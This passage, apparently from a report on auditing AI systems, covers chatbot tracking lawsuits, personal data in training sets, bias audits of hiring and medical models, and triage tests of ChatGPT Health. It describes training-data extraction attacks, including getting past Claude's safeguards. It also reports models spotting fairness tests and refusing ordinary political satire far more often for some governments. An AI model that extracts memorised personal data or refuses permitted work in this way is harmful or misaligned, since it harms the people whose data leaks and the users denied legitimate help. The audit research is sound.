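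Two weeks later Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, sued OpenAI over similar transfers to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). OpenAI asked the judge in August to dismiss the case. The company said the suit misrepresented common website analytics as eavesdropping tools, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). It also argued that Couture had agreed to terms and a privacy policy under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

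This defence shows why a researcher and a court can disagree about what is "undisclosed". A user who reads that OpenAI may disclose her prompts to third parties still doesn't know that Google receives the title of her chat about a pregnancy, but a court may decide that she consented. The court may also ask whether she had a fair chance to see the terms. In a privacy suit against xAI, a judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling concerned a clause about where users could sue, but a company that relies on consent to data sharing could face the same objection.

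### What browser traffic can't show

A company can receive data from a user's browser and pass it on from its own servers, where outside researchers can't record the transfer. The IMDEA researchers found a settings file on Claude's website that listed 11 advertising and analytics services that Anthropic's servers would forward information to. The settings allowed the user's email address to be forwarded but blocked the chat title, and they applied only if the user accepted optional cookies. The file is good evidence of what Anthropic had set up, but the researchers inferred the forwarding from it and did not observe it. Grok's website sent the web addresses and titles of chats to a server whose settings indicated that it would pass them to Meta and TikTok.

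A website's settings can also suggest data transfers that never happen. Websites publish a list of outside domains that may run code on their pages, and Claude's list named 56. A listed domain has permission to run code but hasn't necessarily received any data. ChatGPT's list included Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn, yet the IMDEA researchers recorded no data going to any of them.

Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that staff at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If OpenAI sends chats to reviewers from its own servers, a recording of the user's browser would not show it.

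Researchers also don't know what recipients do with the data. LeakyLM reports no evidence that trackers read conversations. A recipient might delete a chat title within minutes or use it to choose advertisements for years. A tester could look for indirect signs by discussing an unusual subject from one of two otherwise identical accounts, then comparing the advertisements each later receives. A difference would suggest that some company had used the conversation, but it might not show which one, and finding no difference would prove little. Internal records would be better evidence. The IMDEA researchers reported their findings to European data protection authorities, which have the power to demand such records.

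A count of third parties can be especially misleading when the chatbot's owner sells advertising. Jazlan and colleagues found no third parties on Gemini, Meta AI or Duck.ai. Duck.ai removes users' internet addresses before forwarding their questions to AI companies. Gemini sent a page title containing part of the prompt to Google Analytics, which did not count as a third party because Google owns both. Duck.ai, which avoids tracking, therefore has the same count as Gemini, whose owner runs the largest tracker in both studies. Microsoft's Copilot likewise sent data to Clarity through its own domain, but the researchers found no readable conversation text in it.

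Users who suspect an owner of misusing data internally have little evidence to show a court. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit over Gemini's alleged tracking of email, chat and video calls, partly because the users gave too few details about what data Google accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The judge allowed them to try again, but the details they need are in Google's systems rather than their browsers.

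### Personal data in public archives and training sets

Some chats become public because users share them. A researcher found more than 130,000 conversations with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages (404 Media, *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*). Google had earlier listed shared ChatGPT conversations in its search results. A person who shares a link with one friend may not realise that an archive can copy the page and keep the copy after she deletes the original.

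Training sets contain personal data that people never gave to an AI company. In 2025, Rachel Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web that developers use to train image models. They examined about 0.1% of it and found thousands of images of identity documents, including passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also found more than 800 CVs and cover letters that they could match to real people through web searches. Some included details such as a disability or the result of a background check.

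To protect people, CommonPool's creators ran software that detects and blurs faces. Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed about 102 million faces across the collection. Their estimate depends on how well their sample represents the rest, but even a small miss rate leaves many faces visible in a collection of billions of images.

Such an audit proves that personal documents are in the training set, but not that a model trained on them can reproduce any of them. The audit is possible only because CommonPool is public. Companies that keep their training data secret avoid this kind of finding, whatever their data contains.

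### Recovering personal data from models

Researchers can test whether a model has memorised personal data by getting it to produce text and checking that text against the training data. The check is essential because a model can invent a realistic phone number. If the product can search the web, researchers also have to turn that feature off, or they may mistake a search result for memorised data.

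Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2021 on OpenAI's early model GPT-2. They generated 600,000 passages and picked 1,800 candidates using several statistical signs of memorisation, such as the model assigning unusually high probability to the wording. OpenAI helped them check the candidates against the training data, and 604 turned out to be memorised. Some contained names and contact details, including one person's full name, address, email address and phone number. A few of the passages had appeared in only one training document, so the model could memorise a person's details even if they were not widely published.

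In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions it sometimes began to produce passages from that data. ChatGPT had at first seemed less likely to do this because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation instead of continuing a text, but the prompt got around that training. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct examples. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they confirmed matches against a very large collection of web text they had assembled. They told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing.

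That trick no longer works, but models have continued to memorise text. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had recovered most of the first Harry Potter novel from two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They recovered nearly all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards. The web contains many copies of a famous novel, which makes memorisation much more likely. These results are therefore weak evidence about how easily anyone could extract a private person's details from those models, and even weaker evidence about their successors.

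### Unprotected databases

An AI product can also expose personal data through ordinary security mistakes unrelated to its model. McDonald's restaurants used McHire, a website run by the software company Paradox.ai, where a chatbot named Olivia collected job applicants' contact details and asked them screening questions. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in through the staff login page with "123456" as both username and password.

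The login gave them access to a test restaurant, where they applied for a job to see how the system worked. The website identified each application by a number, and when they changed their own number to a lower one, they saw another applicant's contact details and chat with Olivia. The website had checked that they were logged in, but not that they were allowed to see that record.

Carroll and Curry's own application had a number above 64 million, which is the source of the widely reported figure of 64 million exposed applications. The figure is an estimate of how many records someone could have opened, and Paradox.ai said only a fraction of them contained personal information. Carroll and Curry opened only a few records to confirm the flaw, since even a brief look at strangers' data carries legal risk. They reported it on 30 June, and the password stopped working within two hours. Paradox.ai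 said the researchers had seen five applicants' information and nobody else had viewed any, and it announced a programme to reward people who report security flaws.

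## Tests that change one characteristic to find bias

A tester can check whether an applicant's name affects a hiring decision by submitting the same application twice under different names. This is a paired test, in which the tester compares the outputs for two inputs that differ in only one characteristic.

Economists use the method to study employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that CVs with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). A 2022 experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

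Field researchers usually have to vary the CVs as well as the names, because a recruiter would notice two identical CVs. Researchers testing a language model can submit the same CV under both names if the model starts each conversation afresh.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 CVs to a model, each once under name A and once under name B.

| | B shortlisted | B rejected | Total |
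|---|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted | 430 | 90 | 520 |
| A rejected | 40 | 440 | 480 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

The model shortlists name A 52% of the time and name B 47% of the time, a gap of 5 percentage points. Only the 130 pairs with different outcomes tell the tester anything about the gap. If the name made no difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, and about 65 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

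(90 − 40)² ÷ (90 + 40) = 2,500 ÷ 130 ≈ 19.2.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in 20, and one of 19.2 or more less than once in 80,000. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 18.5 here. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2.8 to 7.2 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the tester had used 1,000 CVs for name A and a different 1,000 for name B, the same rates of 52% and 47% would have given a value of only 5.0, which chance produces about once in 40 tests.

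The tester should not report that changing the name altered 13% of the decisions, because models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same prompt, a rate they call the noise floor. Random changes should favour each name about equally, so they account for some of the 130 pairs but not for the split of 90 to 40.

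### Error rates on a balanced set of faces

A tester can't change the race of a real person's face and keep everything else the same. Researchers who study face recognition instead collect photographs of people from several groups, taken in similar conditions, and compare the system's error rates for each group.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is the founding study of this kind. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's software misclassified one in five darker-skinned women, even though it classified 94% of all the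 faces correctly. A later retest found a much smaller gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their gender. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares two kinds of identification error. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a miss fails to link two photographs of the same person.

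To measure false matches, NIST compares portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold, the similarity score above which the algorithm declares a match, so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons are wrong overall. It then calculates the false match rate for each group and ranks algorithms by how much the rates differ. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, and a camera that underexposes dark skin can cause them. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, which can happen if the algorithm's training data included too few people from a group.

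One group's error rate can be many times another's even when both are very small. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times its rate for White men, and stresses that both rates are low. That emphasis is reasonable for a single comparison, such as a phone checking its owner's face, but a police search compares one face with millions. At those rates, comparing one person with a million others from the same group would produce about 100 false matches for a White man and 1,000 for a Black woman. Police searches therefore need much stricter thresholds, and the gap between groups still matters.

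Algorithms also improve quickly, and NIST presentation slides with data up to 2026 list the continued use of old ones as a risk. UK police forces, for example, use an algorithm from Cognitec to run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the government department that bought the algorithm, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it and published the results in December 2025.

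When the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that in limited circumstances the algorithm was "more likely to incorrectly include some demographic groups in its search results". The summary did not give the false positive rates, which are the share of searches that return a false candidate when the person is not in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reported them.

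| Group | False positive rate | False results per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

The rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for White people, a gap that the phrase "some demographic groups" does not convey. The Home Office replies that trained staff check every match and that the algorithm makes no decisions. Those checks probably catch many errors, but the test did not measure how many. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the US after misidentifications.

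Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased version. The Home Office has since bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The laboratory found settings at which the new system searches accurately with no significant difference between groups, so its fairness will depend partly on the settings police choose.

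The laboratory did not make the software, but the body that commissioned the test also runs the system. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

### Language models that judge job applicants

Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers and decide, in one word, whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. They created 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one.

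| Model | Released | Gap in interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results were weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models were tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

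A model that favours Black applicants is also biased, and a tester who looked only for discrimination against them would miss that bias. The study is weaker evidence about how bias has changed over time, because it included only one model from 2023.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable effect of race or gender. They tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated each person, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people. About two of the 36 planned comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and none remained significant. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, too small a difference to be significant after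 the correction.

The researchers checked that their test could detect bias by adding artificial gaps to some of the rankings. The test measured a gap of half a place almost exactly but could not reliably detect a gap of a tenth of a place. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in hiring. They could not set a limit that low for loans or emergency care, so the finding of no effect is less precise in those two areas.

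#### The wording and format of the test

Results from a single prompt can be unstable. Gao and colleagues used one prompt throughout, so the gaps they found reflect that prompt as well as the models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a hiring prompt.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording their instructions made no detectable difference, but the order of candidates did. The first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or gender. Different wording seemed to reverse the result for Black applicants in one part of the test, but the Black and White names there had been attached to different applications, and the effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications. A tester should therefore use several prompts,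 rotate the order of candidates, and check that each name appears with the same CVs.

Models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications with different names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models later described the task as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. These results don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also ranked applications equal when the only difference was a hobby. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality and rotate the names among them.

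#### What a name conveys

A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. If a model gives an applicant named "Lakisha" a lower score, it may be reacting to an assumed social class. That makes little difference to an applicant who loses an interview because of her name, but it affects whether the tester can attribute the result to race. Using many names prevents one unusual name from deciding the result, but it doesn't separate race from class if one group's names tend to suggest lower incomes.

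A model may also fail to recognize the characteristic that the tester changed, so a null result is more convincing when the tester has checked for this. Keita and colleagues added names, memberships and languages to CVs, then asked four models to identify the applicant's group. The models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

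Keita and colleagues also changed several cues at once. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher than female ones. But the versions differed in their adjectives as well as their names and pronouns, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers separated the effect of the adjectives and similar descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions affected the estimate in every case. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half of the cases, where they explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

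This result is consistent with the finding that many models select women for interviews more often than men. An employer's software could shortlist more women and still suggest paying them less, so testing one outcome isn't enough to assess the whole hiring process.

#### From a model's answer to a job offer

A gap in a model's answers may not affect who gets hired. If an employer interviews the 50 highest-scoring applicants out of 1,000, an advantage of 0.05 points changes the result only for people near the cutoff. It could decide many of the places if a lot of applicants have scores close to the cutoff. A recruiter may also overrule the software, or see only the applicants it selected.

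More realistic conditions can also widen a gap. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

The three audits tested general-purpose models with fictitious or anonymised CVs. They did not test the hiring products that companies buy, and they did not track whether anyone got a job offer. They are good evidence that a name can change a model's judgement, but showing how many people missed out on jobs as a result would require an employer's own records.

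### Pain treatment and dialect

Doctors in the United States give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less pain treatment than they give White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. Young and Matthews gave 17 models the same pain cases but changed the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested through a name. A clinician wrote the 50 cases in the main set.

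None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 70 would have looked significant by chance. A less strict correction, applied to each model separately, left a few significant differences, which favoured Black patients. Pain estimates differed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons on the main set. The evidence about strong painkillers is less precise, because a smaller study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended them.

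The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital's system could pass a test for racial bias and still give everyone too much or too little medicine.

Other medical audits have found bias, so this result doesn't show that medical AI in general is unbiased. Young and Matthews cite one audit that changed the patient's sex in emergency cases and found that five models' answers changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the time. Some of these changes may be noise, since the figures count changes in either direction. Another audit found no harmful changes in priority linked to race, but it did find them when a patient had a psychiatric history or was homeless, which a test that varied only race and sex would have missed.

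A tester can also change the dialect of a prompt without mentioning race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that models described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when they wrote in African American English. Training a model to respond carefully to the word "Black" evidently did not remove the bias.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six newer models and found that all were more likely to continue a text in standard American English, even when it began in African American English. When the researchers asked the models whether a text was positive or negative, the answers for the two dialect versions differed in 15% to 53% of pairs. Part of that difference may arise because rewriting a sentence in another dialect can slightly change its meaning.

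Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired sentences in seven German dialects with standard German versions. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Naming the dialect made the bias stronger, the opposite of the pattern with race. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but paid little attention to German dialects.

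### Criticism of governments

The characteristic that changes can also be a government or a political opinion. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Only the target changed in the wording. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

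According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where those laws don't apply. The whole study, which also included questions about opinions and violence, produced 13,524 responses.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
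|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The report is inconsistent about some models. According to its main text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused such a request, but in a separate comparison it refused a quarter of those about Taiwan. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 agree in both places. It refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, once on the grounds that it couldn't critique him "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five about Donald Trump.

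Countries, like names, differ in more than one way. Speech laws can't fully explain the refusals, because models also refused unusually often for Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech. The models' responses often included a warning that a protest flyer could put people in danger. That danger is a plausible reason for caution about Saudi Arabia, and models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. But the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

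When models gave a yes-or-no opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, so their refusals don't show that they support the restrictive ones. The models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often citing the risk to protesters. The Board tested models through programming interfaces with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so people using the companies' own chatbots may see different refusal rates.

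Changing the language of a question can reveal another kind of state influence. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered one, but said in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers attribute such differences to training data that governments have shaped, but found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

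### Partisan slant and the dispute over neutrality

Counting refusals is fairly simple, but judging whether an answer is politically slanted requires a standard. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States for their views on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate answers from five models. They define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally.

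On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher on the liberal side, but by smaller margins. Grok's answers scored almost the same on both sides, but liberals liked them less than they liked the other models' answers.

A general dislike of AI answers among conservatives doesn't explain the lean. The researchers had also asked GPT-5.4 to write one paragraph for each side, and those answers scored 0.69 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives.

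Approval is still an imperfect standard, since people can approve of a wrong answer. Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions mainly about values. Some participants rejected the idea of balance, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

The result also depends on what the tester asks. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and the models generally agreed most with parties on the left. He then asked leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's official summaries. Most of these models were closest to parties in the centre.

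Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A tester who had used only progressive proposals would have called it right-wing. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision 98% of the time, so it may have been recalling some of the results. Recalling them would also have moved its votes closer to those of centrist parties, which are often on the winning side in Switzerland.

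Developers use their own standards to measure political bias. Anthropic gives a model requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test based on realistic conversations. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

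Even with an agreed definition, the grader can affect the score. Anthropic normally has Claude grade the answers. When it used GPT-5 to grade a sample of 250 prompts, Llama 4's scores changed the most, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

The dispute has practical consequences in the United States. Stray and colleagues note that the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025. Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) reports that a year later the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons.

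*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias can't be well defined because neutrality isn't well defined. *NewsBench* (2026) agrees that no single scale can capture neutrality, but it checks answers against explicit rules written by experts. The second approach is more useful. A tester can show that a model readily criticises one president and refuses to criticise another, even if she hasn't decided what a neutral opinion of either would be. She does have to decide whether the two requests deserve equal treatment. Equally persuasive essays for and against a carbon tax are even-handed, but a model that gives equal weight to true and false accounts of who won an election misleads its users.

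## Measuring the accuracy of advice with scripted cases and real users

To measure whether advice is right, a tester needs reference answers. She gets them from experts or official records before the test, then scores each output against them.

To test medical advice, a tester usually writes short cases, such as a man with asthma whose inhaler has stopped helping. Several doctors separately decide how urgently each patient needs care. The tester then submits each case many times, changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, and counts how often the system's advice matches the doctors'. Under-triage is advising someone to seek care less urgently than the case requires, and over-triage is the opposite. The two errors need to be counted separately because an unnecessary trip to hospital usually does much less harm than a missed emergency.

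When doctors disagree about a case, the tester can accept more than one answer or drop the case. Dropping it makes the scoring clearer but the test easier than real medicine, where many patients don't fit a guideline.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results, which made 60 cases. Three physicians on the team used published guidelines to assign one correct level of care to half the cases and two acceptable levels to the other half.

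The researchers submitted every case under 16 conditions. These combined the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's sex, an obstacle to care such as limited insurance, and a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". That produced 960 answers, each from a new conversation. The results for the cases with a single correct level were:

| Correct level of care | Answers | Share correct |
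|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by telling them to book an appointment, and sent none of them to an emergency department. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, the figure that news reports repeated.

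The 64 emergency answers came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The failures were very uneven.

| Scenario | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In a supplementary test with cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health gave 128 answers and under-triaged no one. Including those answers would cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses real emergencies, because the mix of conditions tested doesn't match the mix among real patients.

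The asthma answers are still worrying. One ChatGPT Health answer described the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but concluded that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Most of the answers advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Misleading remarks had a strong effect, but only in the borderline cases where physicians had accepted two levels of care. In those cases, the recommended level shifted in 3.3% of answers without a remark (8 of 240) and 13.3% with one (32 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give a ratio of about 4.5, and the higher figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The remarks rarely made the advice clearly unsafe, since 30 of the 32 answers that shifted after a remark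 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted, and only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care.

Race and sex had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment. The results are compatible with under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients. For ketoacidosis with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

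### How the answer format changes the score

Unlike prompts from patients, the researchers' prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues investigated how much these instructions affected the score.

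The researchers used ablation, which means removing or changing one part of a test at a time to find out which part produces the result. They wrote their own asthma case and changed only how the model could answer. Each model answered 25 times in each format.

| Model | Emergency care, choosing a letter | Emergency care, writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
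| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues first published this work in March 2026, concluding that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since run a stricter test and narrowed that claim. They gave six models the 60 original cases in four formats, without the misleading remarks or obstacles to care. A physician checked the versions rewritten in a patient's words and had the team replace eight that had changed the content or urgency.

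| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did worse when they wrote freely, probably largely because of the scoring. The scale has a level for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and one for going to an emergency department now, but nothing in between. In free text, the models typically told the ketoacidosis patient to check his glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The AI models that graded the answers often scored this as 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text failure on the emergency cases was this kind of same-day advice. It may be fine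 for a patient who follows all of it, but it could be dangerous for one who reads "today" and waits until the evening.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers tested general-purpose models through programming interfaces, because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the differences between formats may reflect changes in the advice as well as in the scoring. The 16.7% is not directly comparable with the original 52%, which covers all 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four prompts that both teams used.

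However, format doesn't fully explain the asthma failure. All six models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in both runs when given the original prompt with test results. ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 answers, and it failed on the same version that the six models passed. It might have done better in free text, but only a test of the product could show that.

The reference answer for the symptoms-only asthma case is open to dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating a patient whose rising carbon dioxide signals respiratory failure, but this version of the case gives no carbon dioxide reading. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think that a patient who could still speak in full sentences needed to go to an emergency department. Excluding that case, 18 of ChatGPT Health's 48 answers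 (38%) under-triaged the patient.

Together, the studies support only the conclusion that in January 2026, when ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter, it repeatedly recommended dangerously slow care for a worsening asthma attack with measurable warning signs. They don't show that it misses half of all emergencies.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the original study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said the tool is meant for continuing conversations in which people can ask follow-up questions and add context.

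The objection has some merit. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made the level of urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. A test that scores only the first reply can't show how such a conversation would end. But real conversations could also go worse than the test suggests, because patients leave out symptoms that a physician would include in a written case. OpenAI's records of real conversations could help settle the question, but outside testers don't have them. Testers could still write the patient's replies in advance and hold a whole conversation with the product, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend.

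The product has also changed since January. OpenAI reported in June that its newer free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its leading models on a set of health evaluations. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider release to US users on 23 July. The Mount Sinai researchers plan to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

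### Grading advice by the harm it could do

A single level of care leaves out most of what a doctor recommends, such as tests, drugs and follow-up visits. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded whole treatment plans in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, disguised the patients, and made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice.

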